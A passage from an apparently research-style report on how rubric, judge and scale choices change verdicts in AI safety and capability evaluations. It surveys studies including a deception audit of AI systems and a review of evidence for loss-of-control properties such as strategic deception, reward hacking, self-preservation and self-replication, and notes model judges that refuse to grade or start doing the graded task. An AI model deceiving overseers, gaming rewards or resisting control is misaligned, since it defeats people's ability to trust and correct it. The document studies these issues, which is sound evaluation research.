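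| Late-heavy | Yes | 28 (12.0) | Below | 100 | Crossed |
| Equal | Yes | 32.5 (13.5) | Below | 100 | Crossed |
| Early-heavy | Yes | 37 (15.1) | Below | 100 | Crossed |
| Late-heavy | No | 42 (8.8) | Below | 100 | Crossed |
| Equal (the original) | No | 57.5 (7.5) | Crossed | 100 | Crossed |
| Early-heavy | No | 73 (6.5) | Crossed | 100 | Crossed |

Eight of the twelve specifications give the original verdict, so the survival share is 67 percent. A specification curve of these results would rise from 28 to 73 over the first six points, crossing the cut score between the fourth and fifth, and then stay flat at 100. The marks under the curve would show that every point in the flat part is a best-attempt specification.

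The means span 45 points, but as *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* points out, a range does not show how uncertain each result is. The gate raises the standard error here because it splits the attempts into zeros and high scores. The original mean is only one standard error above the cut score, so another ten attempts could have reversed the verdict under the developer's own rubric.

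### Finding the decisive choice

The choice of aggregation changes the verdict most often. Six pairs of specifications differ only in aggregation, one in each row of the table, and four of them produce opposite verdicts, a switch rate of 67 percent. The switch rate is 33 percent for the gate (two of six pairs) and 17 percent for the weights (two of twelve).

After this result, the evaluator needs to consult the policy, because rescoring cannot show whether the capability threshold concerns typical attempts, which call for the mean, or persistent users, for whom the best attempt matters. If the policy specifies typical attempts, the evaluator should drop the six specifications that use the best attempt. Only two of the remaining six support the original verdict, and the choice that matters most is then whether to apply the gate. In two of the three pairs that differ only in the gate, the two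 specifications give different verdicts. The next question is whether an attempt that stops before C has any practical value.

If the policy concerns persistent users, the score of 100 should be read alongside the number of attempts, because more attempts can only raise the best score. A model that completes all four steps 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of doing so at least once in ten attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance in fifty. A cut score for the best attempt therefore means little without a stated number of attempts.

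### The survival share depends on what the evaluator admits

The six best-attempt specifications all rest on the same transcript, which gets full marks under every set of weights and passes the gate. An analyst could reasonably count them as one result, or could add another aggregation method, such as the median, which is less sensitive to a single lucky attempt, or the second-best attempt, which requires the model to have done well twice. These choices change the share a good deal, even though the model and its ten transcripts stay the same.

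| Specifications admitted | Number that cross | Survival share |
|---|---|---|
| The original twelve | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| The mean only | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| The mean, with the best attempt counted once | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| The original twelve plus the median | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| The original twelve plus the second-best attempt | 14 of 18 | 78% |

An evaluator who reports only "67 percent" leaves out most of what the exercise found. The full table of specifications takes little more space, and readers can exclude any rows they find unreasonable.

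All these figures also keep the cut score at 50. Suppose the developer chose 50 because an attempt that completes A and B earns that score, and experts considered such an attempt barely dangerous. The same attempt earns 30 under late-heavy weights and 70 under early-heavy ones. With those as cut scores, all three ungated means cross, by 7.5, 12 and 3 points, so the choice of weights no longer changes the result. Under the gate, the reference attempt earns zero, so every model would cross, and the experts would have to choose a different reference attempt.

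### Three levels of cost

The twelve specifications above take little work to compute. New weights, gates, aggregation rules and cut scores need only arithmetic on stored criterion scores, which a spreadsheet can handle. For larger evaluations, developers can use existing software such as Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework. According to *Scoring Metrics*, part of Inspect's documentation, users can combine repeated attempts by mean, median, maximum or the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and can compute several of these at once. They can also add their own metrics, such as the share of attempts at or above a chosen score. A developer can declare in advance which number is the headline result, and Inspect records the declaration in the log. Otherwise, Inspect uses the first metric of the first score, so the headline figure may reflect only the order in which someone listed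 the metrics.

New wording or a new scale takes more work, because the judge has to read the transcripts again. If the judge is a language model, this means new model calls but no new attempts by the model under test. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to apply a different scorer to a saved log and includes a short script that rescores one log with four different judge models. By default, Inspect adds the new scores beside the old ones, which suits a multiverse analysis. UK AISI's *inspect score*, the manual page for the rescoring command, warns that the command runs code named in the log, so outside reviewers should rescore other people's logs only if they trust them.

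The number of calls depends on the number of wordings, which is much smaller than the number of specifications. If an evaluator writes three versions of the level descriptions and combines each with the twelve specifications above, there are 36 specifications but only three rounds of judging, because the evaluator can calculate the results for all twelve combinations from one round.

Each round needs a repeat because model judges do not always give the same answer twice. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and ran every set at least twice. Repeating the default instructions changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2 percent of prompts. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed it on 26.9 percent, only 6.7 points more than the average change from rerunning those two sets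 of instructions. Without the repeats, a reader would have attributed the whole 26.9 percent to the new criteria. Each set needs its own repeat because the change on rerunning ranged from 2.0 to 21.2 percent. The study took 17,000 calls, all completed in one day. Yorke advises choosing a small set of plausible alternatives in advance, which also limits the cost.

Handling judge failures and validating the judges may cost more than the model calls themselves. Dubois and colleagues report that model judges sometimes refuse to assess a transcript, or start doing the task in it instead of grading it. Evaluators should not record either response as a score of zero. Dubois and colleagues also recommend checking a judge against human labels, including on some cases near the threshold, and repeating the check whenever the judge model changes. An evaluator who tries four judges has to validate each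 of them.

Programming errors add to the cost. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (Gu, Jun and Althoff, 2023) notes that five choices with four options each already make 1,024 specifications, and that a bug may affect only a few of them. It recommends running a small selection first and fixing what breaks. In a rubric analysis, the dangerous bugs are likely to be those that give wrong results without an error message, such as a gate applied to the wrong criterion, so it is worth working out a few specifications by hand, as above, and comparing them with the program's results.

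### What new expert grading would cost

Rescoring costs the most when experts do the grading. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available basis for estimating that cost. This Amazon study examined whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The sizes of its three groups imply about 700 plans, counting one group twice because it planned twice. Each plan received at least four expert reviews, and up to six if the scores were far apart.

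Regrading all 700 plans under one new rubric would take about 2,800 reviews, at four reviews per plan. Twelve new rubrics would take about 34,000, or roughly 50,000 if every plan needed six reviews. The study had 67 experts, so even the lower figure comes to about 500 reviews each. Gupta and colleagues do not say how long a review took. If it took an hour, which is only a guess, 34,000 reviews would take one person about 19 working years. A model judge that graded each plan twice under each of the twelve rubrics would need about 17,000 calls, roughly as many as Yorke made in a day.

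Few evaluators would need all 34,000 reviews. Amazon's experts rated accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success separately for each stage of a plan, so someone with those ratings could try many weightings and gates without asking the experts again. New reviews are necessary only when a rubric requires a judgement that nobody has made, such as whether a novice would notice a missing step. A sensible plan might include one or two such rubrics and many variations on each that need only recalculation. Recalculating before commissioning new reviews also helps the evaluator decide what to ask the experts. If recalculation alone reverses the verdict, the evaluator already knows that the verdict is fragile and can reserve the experts' time for the choice that reversed it.

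Gupta and colleagues describe relying on experts as a significant constraint on cost and scale. They suggest that AI systems could give preliminary scores for experts to validate, provided someone first calibrates this combination against fully human grading. This calibration is important for a threshold decision because a consistently lenient model judge would shift every specification in the same direction, and the survival share would still look high despite the error.

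### Scoring less than everything

There are two ways to cut the work further: score fewer specifications, or score fewer transcripts.

Liu and colleagues compared ways of sampling specifications from large multiverses. The simplest draws them at random. A "round robin" goes through every option of every choice in turn and draws a random specification that uses it. A third method, sketching, favours specifications that carry the most information about a simple linear model of the results. The last two were up to twice as fast as random sampling, and on average needed about 20 percent of the multiverse to rank the most influential choices accurately, which would be about 205 of 1,024 specifications.

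Both methods can over-represent some options when certain combinations are excluded, so the evaluator has to correct for this before estimating a survival share. A sample is also weak evidence that no reasonable rubric would reverse the verdict. Suppose ten of the 1,024 specifications put the model over the cut score. A random sample of 205 has about a one in ten chance of missing all ten. For a rule-out evaluation, those ten may be the most important part of the result, so sampling is better suited to finding the decisive choice than to clearing a model. Sampling saves money only if it reduces the number of wordings the judge must apply, so there is no reason to sample among weights.

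Rescoring only the borderline transcripts would probably save work, and Yorke's results give some support for doing so. When the judge repeated the comparisons under the same default instructions, the outcome changed on 43.4 percent of the prompts where it had seen no difference between the answers, but on only about 5 percent of those with the two largest margins. Changes to the criteria also had more effect on close cases.

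A new gate can change more than the borderline scores. In the invented case, the borderline attempts under the original rubric are the four that score exactly 50. If the evaluator applies the gate only to those four, the mean falls to 37.5. The correct mean is 32.5, because the gate also removes the points of the two weakest attempts, which were far below the cut score.

A random sample of the other transcripts guards against this. Out of 700 plans, an evaluator might regrade all 150 that lie close to the cut score and 100 drawn at random from the remaining 550. The estimated mean under the new rubric is then

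(150 × mean of the borderline plans + 550 × mean of the random sample)/700.

This takes 1,000 reviews per rubric instead of 2,800, but the standard error is somewhat larger. It works for estimating the mean score. It is less reliable for finding the best attempt, because the random sample might miss a plan that scored poorly under the old rubric but would score highest under the new one.

### Letting AI agents run the analysis

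Gao and Xiao offer the clearest evidence on how much money and time a full multiverse takes when AI agents do the work. They chose ten studies with available data and code from a management journal. For each study, agents reproduced the published result, then listed and graded the options, wrote a program to run the valid combinations, and checked one another's work. The agents proposed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The final grids produced 1,755 estimates. Each study cost $28 to $96 in model charges and took 2.0 to 4.9 hours of agent time.

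Gao and Xiao counted a specification as supporting the published conclusion if its estimate had the same sign as the published one and was statistically significant. The share that did so ranged from zero, in two papers, to 78 percent for one of the outcomes in another. They measured the influence of a choice by how much this share differed between its options. In one paper, 58 percent of specifications with the published definition of the outcome supported the conclusion, against 2 percent with an alternative definition, a difference of 56 percentage points. In the eight papers where at least one specification supported the conclusion, the most influential choice changed the share by 15 to 93 points. In the invented case, the choice of aggregation changes the corresponding share by 67 points, from 33 percent with the mean to 100 percent with the best attempt.

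This measure differs slightly from the switch rate. If a choice pushes some specifications over the line and an equal number back, the two effects cancel in Gao and Xiao's measure but not in the switch rate. Gao and Xiao found that a single choice often matters a great deal. This is encouraging for rubric analysis because it suggests that an evaluator may be able to narrow a long list of doubts to one or two worth investigating. They also found that the published papers had mostly said little about the choices that mattered most. In five of the ten papers, the data did not support an explicit claim about a particular choice, such as a claim that it made no difference.

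Some rubric analyses will cost more. The agents ran regressions on existing datasets, which resembles the arithmetic level above, and the cost figures exclude expert grading and the time of the people who selected the papers, reviewed each configuration and checked the final reports. The checking was necessary, because the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy, and 41 other major errors, before anyone reported a result.

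The results also depended on which model listed the options. When Gao and Xiao repeated the process with another company's model, the overall verdict was the same for six of the ten papers. For one paper, the second model's proposals never included a control that the first model had applied throughout, and survival was 46 percent instead of 10 percent. In every such case they observed, leaving out an option made the published conclusion look more secure, and they recommend combining proposals from several models. Human proposals still seem worth including, because none of the 150 agents in a pilot used an approach that 58 percent of human research teams had chosen for the same hypotheses. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this.

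### Transcripts that few people may read

Some transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations may also contain information that the developer cannot safely share. It may then be impossible to hire more experts or send the text to another company's model, whatever the budget. Gao and Xiao raise a milder form of this problem when they say that unpublished research should not go to commercial AI systems without suitable infrastructure and consent. A developer can run the judge on its own secure computers, but that limits which judge models it can use.

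Removing the sensitive passages only partly solves the problem. Dubois and colleagues list filtering out sensitive information as a normal part of preparing a transcript database, and for many purposes it does no harm. But if a rubric scores technical accuracy, the deleted passages are often the ones that earn points. A judge who sees the edited plan may find it incomplete and score it too low, which is more dangerous than scoring it too high.

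Without reading anything sensitive, outsiders can do the level of the analysis that takes the least work. In the invented case, they could calculate the results under all twelve specifications from a table with ten rows and four columns that shows which attempt completed which step, with the steps labelled only A to D. A developer that released such a table would let anyone test other weights, gates, aggregation rules and cut scores. Readers would still have to trust the developer's judges on whether each attempt completed each step, because only someone with access to the transcripts could check.

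## Studies that scored the same outputs with different scorers

When two scorers grade the same stored outputs, any difference between their results comes from the scorers, because the model's behaviour is fixed. Researchers published several such comparisons in 2026, mostly on tests of whether models behave safely. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines five published benchmarks that measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Each has its own prompts and its own scorer, meaning the judge, instructions, scale and threshold that together classify an answer as "safe" or "unsafe". All five take their harm categories from large AI providers' usage policies, which is a reason to expect their results to agree.

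### Five scorers for one set of answers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested all 25 pairings of five prompt sets and five scorers on 13 open models. Four were standard chat models, three were "abliterated" versions, modified to remove the tendency to refuse, and six were popular adaptations, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that answer. The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

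| Scorer | Judge model | What makes an answer unsafe | Unsafe rate on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | It provides some level of answer | 0.974 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 0.45 |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | It raises an ethical concern | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | It scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking policy | about 0.29 |
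| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | It contains specific harmful details | about 0.12 |

Suppose a regulator set a limit under which an unsafe rate of 0.30 or more on these prompts is unacceptable (an invented rule). The models are far above this limit under the benchmark's own scorer. They also fail under two of the other four scorers, but pass under the remaining two. Counting the original scorer, the verdict is the same under three of the five, a survival share of 60 percent.

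Some of that disagreement arises only because some scorers are stricter than others. A limit of 0.30 makes little sense for a scorer that flags almost any answer, and setting a separate limit for each scorer might remove much of the conflict. Khan and Hadfield-Menell take the 0.974 as a sign that this judge no longer separates current models, and they exclude the scorer from their model comparisons. But three of the remaining scorers use the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and their results still range from 0.29 to 0.45, so the choice of judge model can't explain the whole spread.

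To measure the typical effect, the researchers held the prompts fixed and swapped scorers, then held the scorer fixed and swapped prompts. Swapping scorers gave a median standard deviation of 0.155 in the unsafe rate, against 0.099 for swapping prompts. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models. The researchers call this comparison suggestive because the sample is small and the p-value is right at 0.05. Each scorer combined a rubric, a judge and a scale that weren't varied separately, so the design can't show how much of the 0.155 came from each.

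Disagreement also depended on the prompts. Scorers differed least (standard deviations of about 0.11) on the prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which looked for requests with specific, checkable answers or for behaviours that a single text could carry out. They differed most on the HarmEval prompts (0.197), which a filter had selected for toxic wording. Many of the largest disagreements concerned answers that explain how something harmful works without giving instructions, or that refuse but then discuss the topic.

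JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent results across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict requirement for specific harmful details. Their explanation is plausible, but a scorer that flags few answers also has less room to vary. Consistent results do not show that the scorer correctly identifies dangerous answers.

### The order of models and the level of their scores

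The top and bottom of the ranking changed little between benchmarks. Gemma-2, a standard chat model, was always among the three safest, and two of the three abliterated models were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, with one finance model moving across nine rank positions and two other adapted models across six. The scorer did not cause all of these shifts, because the prompts also changed.

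This fits the earlier point that a result far from the cut score is hard to overturn. It also suggests that a threshold stated relative to a clear extreme ("no less safe than Gemma-2") would depend less on the choice of scorer than one stated as a rate, because a scorer's severity affects whether a rate passes a fixed cut score but not how the models rank.

In *ASSERT*, a Microsoft team led by Fogliato and Palia (2026) tested both the order and the level with what they call a multiverse analysis of a deception audit. Three AI systems each held 120 six-turn conversations with a simulated user. Three judges then applied the same ten-criterion rubric to the stored conversations, and a conversation counted as compliant only if it passed every applicable criterion. The table gives the percentage of compliant conversations.

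| Judge | GPT-5.5 under test | Opus 4.7 under test | Grok 4.3 under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 is the most honest system according to one judge and the least honest according to another. If a company released only systems with at least 90 percent compliance (again an invented rule), each of the three would pass with at least one judge and fail with at least one. Five repeats with the GPT-5.5 judge on GPT-5.5's own conversations stayed between 81 and 83 percent, so randomness in the judge is not the reason for these differences.

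Two judges can produce similar totals but disagree about many individual conversations, so similar totals don't show that the judges are interchangeable. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges gave GPT-5.5 nearly the same rate, 82 and 80 percent, but they disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations. Of the 36 conversations that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 10. Opus more often flagged cases where the system gave way slightly under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors.

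Fogliato and colleagues also changed how much evidence the rubric required before a judge could flag a criterion, which raised the rate from about 80 to above 90 percent. They advise that a gap between systems should probably not decide a release if it is smaller than the shift that reasonable alternative specifications produce. The same advice applies to the gap between a score and a cut score.

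### Specification curves that mostly leave the scorer alone

The largest of these studies, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), has two specification curves. It tested six models on their own and inside three "scaffolds", programs that pass a question through several model calls before returning an answer. The October 2026 version analyses 60,112 scored outputs from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, telling users what they want to hear, and refusing the right requests. The map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts and merges the answers, lowered the overall share of safe answers from 75.9 to 68.6 percent.

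The primary curve has 18 specifications, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating answers that the scoring program could not read. Map-reduce significantly lowered measured safety in all 18, with the odds of a safe answer between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds without a scaffold. The exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 specifications. Of the 256 that include map-reduce, 91 percent show a significant decline in measured safety.

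The result was less stable for a second scaffold, "multi-agent", in which another copy of the model criticises the draft answer. This scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2 percent of the exploratory specifications, but the main analysis found a small, significant decline of 0.8 points. The exploratory analysis uses five models instead of six and differs in other choices, so the two analyses don't estimate quite the same thing. Reporting only one of them would have misled readers about how settled the question is.

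However, these curves are of little use for a question about rubrics, because they mostly vary which data are included and how the statistics are done. The only scoring choice in the primary curve is how to treat unreadable answers, which can change the direction of a result. With the third scaffold, ReAct, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks fell by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe and rose by 0.6 if they were left out.

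Gringras's registered plan was much broader. It listed 29 choices, six of them about scoring (including which judge to use), and anticipated 1,000 to 2,000 specifications. The finished curves vary three and nine choices, and the paper lists this reduction among its departures from the plan. Eighteen out of eighteen is therefore good evidence that the map-reduce result doesn't depend on one model or one benchmark, but it is almost no evidence of what another rubric would have found.

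### When the scoring method itself changes

A separate comparison in the same paper comes closer. One of the four benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. An early version of the paper used a keyword classifier, which looks for typical refusal phrases, to score the responses, although the registered plan called for a language model as judge. Gringras later scored all 11,622 responses with the planned judge. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect).

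Using the keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of the paper's five exploratory findings:

| Exploratory finding | Keyword classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Collapse in three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's "softening" on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
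| Sub-questions that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Types of "safety architecture" | Three distinct types | Distinct only on clear-cut requests |

The classifier tended to mistake long-winded answers for partial compliance. Keyword matching may be a worse method, which would make the choice of scorer a Type N decision in Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, meaning that analysts have good reason to prefer one option. But evaluators have commonly used such classifiers, and readers of the early version could not tell that the findings depended on one.

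A second language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the first on 94.7 percent of the 3,451 records in the validation comparison. In a smaller check with GPT-5.2, agreement on this benchmark was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.49. If the first judge and Claude Opus 4.6 had been the only alternatives, the survival share would probably have been high, and the dependence on the scoring method would have stayed hidden.

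Neither curve covers the scoring decisions that Gringras held fixed. One of these is which option to count as the answer when a model mentions several in one response. Counting the last option instead of the first raised Llama 4's accuracy on the bias benchmark from 76.7 to 93.0 percent in one condition. This one-line change to the scoring program hardly affected the other models. The last-answer rule is easy to defend, since Llama 4 tends to reason aloud before it answers.

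Outright errors are even harder to catch this way. In a side experiment, the scoring program read the pronoun "I" as answer option I. Two agent frameworks scored 48 points apart before this was fixed and 15 points apart afterward. Gringras notes that the specification curve did not detect the error, which was found only when someone read the raw outputs next to their scores. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the same project, describes a similar case from 2024, in which government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to token limits and the way their programs read the answers. A multiverse analysis covers only the choices someone has thought to list, so it cannot replace reading transcripts.

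### Reviewers who rescored their own verdicts

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 published studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deceiving people or copying itself to other computers. They scored the studies instead of transcripts, but their procedure otherwise resembles a threshold decision, with written criteria, a scale, an aggregation rule and a final label.

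Three authors rated each study "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. A single "insufficient" made the study "speculative". Otherwise, the property it examined was judged plausible or implausible depending on what the study had found, "weakly" if most ratings were "caution" and "highly" if most were "reasonable". Further rules combined the studies of each property.

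They then worked out what a conservative and a generous rater would have concluded. For example, a conservative rater would call a study of a single model family "insufficient" as a guide to other settings, while a generous one would choose "caution" if that family was representative of leading models.

| Property | Original label | Conservative rater | Generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking and self-preservation (the same for each) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
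| Agency | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

No property keeps its label in all three columns, and only six of the 16 new labels match the original. Most of the changes are in strength. The verdict changes direction only for situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Three studies found against it, including the strongest in the review, and three weaker ones found in favour. A strict rater presumably discounts the weaker studies, leaving mostly negative evidence.

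"Conservative" here means demanding about evidence, not cautious about risk. The conservative rater downgrades five warnings from "weakly plausible" to "speculative". A capability rubric that gives no credit for an incomplete plan similarly makes a finding of danger harder to reach. A developer that promises "strict" or "conservative" scoring should therefore say whether it means demanding about evidence or cautious about risk.

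The table probably exaggerates how far real reviewers would differ, because both raters are hypothetical and each is strict or lenient about everything at once. Uuk and colleagues used an AI model to help work through the alternatives, and two of them made the final decisions. They did not vary the aggregation rules, though, and a rule under which one "insufficient" did not fail the whole study might have changed other labels. Their approach is still a good model for reporting, because readers can see which conclusions are firm and which depend on how strict the rater is, and it required no new experiments.

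### Partial progress and correct answers

The comparison closest to a capability test is in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026). AI agents received raw measurements of gene activity at different places in tissue samples and had to work out a specific scientific conclusion, such as which features mark the parts of a tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. A program marked a run as passed only if the structured final answer was right. Separately, four language models scored 792 of the runs against rubrics that gave credit for progress through the essential decisions, such as choosing the correct comparison.

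Only 47 of the 792 runs (5.9 percent) passed, but rubric scores were above zero for 94.2 percent of the runs that all four judges had scored. Passing runs averaged 72.2 percent on the rubric and failing runs averaged 45.8 percent, so the two methods are related. A randomly chosen passing run has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing run about 79 percent of the time.

That relationship is too loose to support a cut score. Even among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, only about a third had the right answer. The averages for whole models can mislead as well. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most passes, with 8 out of 72, and averaged 46.5 percent on the rubric. GPT-5.4, run with the same software, passed 4 out of 72 and averaged about 63. With an invented cut score of 50, GPT-5.4 would be over the line and Gemini under it, although Gemini was right twice as often.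 (The counts are small enough for the difference in passes to be luck.)

The judges agreed closely with one another. The average correlation between two judges was 0.93, and their scores for the same run differed by about 6 points. But that agreement doesn't show that the rubric rewards the right things. All four judges also came from OpenAI or Anthropic, as did the models whose runs scored highest. Diks and colleagues mention that the style of the runs and of the judges may have influenced the scores.

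The pass-fail test is also flawed because it rejects valid answers that its writers did not anticipate. Diks and colleagues suggest that Gemini's odd combination of results may reflect a weakness in either the rubrics or the answer keys. They use the rubric only for diagnosis and keep the pass-fail result as the official score.

A developer deciding on a capability threshold may not have that option, because partial progress can itself be dangerous. Diks and colleagues read 75 of the runs and found some in which the agent did most of the analysis correctly but picked the wrong final answer. Such a run is little use to a novice who can't spot the mistake, but an expert could correct the last step and still save most of the work. The pass-fail test suits a threshold about novices working alone, and a rubric with partial credit suits one about experts who want to work faster. Reporting both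 scores would at least show which users the verdict is about.

### From harmful answers to dangerous abilities

Most of the evidence above concerns whether a model refuses, tells the truth or avoids bias. Someone scoring a plan for a capability evaluation must instead decide whether the plan would work. Gringras did not test dangerous capabilities, partly because doing so could reveal new methods of attack, but calls testing them the most urgent next step. Khan and Hadfield-Menell name cyber and biological risks as areas for later work.

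Scorers may disagree less about capabilities, because whether a step in a protocol is correct is a more factual matter than whether an answer "raises an ethical concern". In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's data, different benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order for fraud (an average correlation of 0.84) but not for privacy (0.29), where it is less clear what counts as harm. If technical accuracy is more like fraud than privacy in this respect, rubrics for it should conflict less.

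The biology benchmark suggests the opposite. A program can check the answers to its questions, yet the two scoring methods gave very different results for the same runs. Long tasks leave many places to award or withhold partial credit, and the plans that developers score for dangerous capabilities are often long. Experts would probably agree more about single steps than about the value of an incomplete plan, which is what they usually have to judge for a threshold decision.

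These studies show that changing the scorer can reverse a verdict on the same outputs, but not how often this would happen for a capability threshold. The cut scores in the examples above are invented, and the researchers chose their material for other purposes. None of the studies had each scorer grade human answers, so they can't fully separate a harsher scale from a real disagreement about danger.

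A direct test would score the stored transcripts of one biological or cyber evaluation, and the work of the human experts who set its baseline, under several developers' rubrics. Until someone runs that test, a developer can do what Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend for safety benchmarks: publish the full scoring configuration, the alternatives it considered, and how the result changes under them. They point out that laws such as the EU's AI Act require evaluations but don't settle what counts as valid evidence, which leaves developers wide discretion over the scorer and the threshold.

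## Experiments that change only the rubric

The scorers in the previous comparisons differed in rubric, judge and scale at once. Other experiments keep the judge and the stored outputs fixed and edit only the rubric. Scores should not change under a meaning-preserving perturbation, which rewords the criteria, reorders them or relabels the scale. A meaning-changing perturbation, which makes a criterion stricter or reverses it, should change at least some scores.

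A rubric multiverse needs a judge whose scores change when a rubric's meaning changes but not when only its wording does. Equivalent rubrics will appear to conflict if rewording alone moves the scores, and the verdict will look more robust than it is if the scores don't respond to a real change.

### Relabelling the scale

The simplest edit changes only the numbers that the judge may give. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. Each model used 16 scales. These allowed either decimals or whole numbers only, had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and were either centred on zero (such as −5 to 5) or free of negative numbers (such as 0 to 10). The researchers converted every score to a fraction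 of its scale,

(score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

and compared pairs of scales that differed in one feature.

Changing one feature moved a text's score by 0.085 to 0.098 on average, or roughly nine points on a 100-point rubric. When the researchers divided the range into low, middle and high thirds, 18 to 20 percent of texts moved to a different third. Some movement is unavoidable because a 3-point whole-number scale can't represent a score of 0.7. But switching between decimals and whole numbers moved about as many texts to a different third on 21-point scales as on 3-point ones. The measure also includes any variation between runs of the same prompt, so the effect of the scale itself is probably somewhat smaller.

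Shifts in individual scores can cancel out in a mean, but for toxicity they did not. When decimals were allowed, the models put 47 to 52 percent of comments in the top third on scales centred on zero, but only 12 to 22 percent on scales without negative numbers. They seem to have treated zero as "not toxic" even when it was the midpoint, which pushed mildly toxic comments into the upper half. Under a hypothetical rule that no more than 30 percent of comments may fall in the top third, the same set of comments would fail on the zero-centred scales and pass on the others. Completeness and technical accuracy, like toxicity, run from absence to full presence, so an evaluator has good reason to exclude scales with negative numbers from the alternatives.

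A detailed rubric did not help. Jo and colleagues ran everything with and without one, and the average shifts differed by less than 0.01. Raising the three open models from the lowest to the highest reasoning level helped only slightly, reducing the average shift by at most 0.016.

### Rewording and reordering

*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to make scores depend less on a rubric's wording. A model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. The judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and quotes the text that supports the mark, and a program checks the quotes. The system then adjusts the scores to match the distribution of human scores on a small labelled sample.

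The table compares this system with four other methods under the original rubrics. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was the judge throughout, and every method got the same final adjustment, based on 200 labelled examples. The figures are weighted kappas, which measure agreement with human scores and penalise large disagreements more heavily.

| Method | School essays | Summaries | English learners' essays | Text generated from data |
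|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| A separate score for each trait (MTS) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Extract evidence, then score it (AutoScore) | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Checklist questions (CheckEval) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Hong and colleagues then repeated the scoring with the rubric in reverse order and with a paraphrased rubric. Agreement stayed fairly stable for RULERS and shifted more for methods that rely on the raw rubric. The gap was smaller for text generated from data, where the rubric is short and clear. They plot these results without listing the values, so the exact shifts are hard to state.

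Stable agreement with people is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final adjustment replaces each score with the human score at the same position in the ranking. If a paraphrase makes the judge harsher on every essay and the evaluator refits the adjustment for that paraphrase, the adjustment can hide the change, as equating can. An evaluator who uses such a system should also compare the raw scores.

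### Reversing the criterion

The most drastic meaning-changing perturbation is to make a criterion require the opposite. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with specific criteria written by clinicians. They sampled 1,000 conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and LLaMA. Another model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, scored the same answers under both versions. Its verdicts reversed for only 16.8 percent of the Gemma answers and 32.2 percent of the LLaMA answers.

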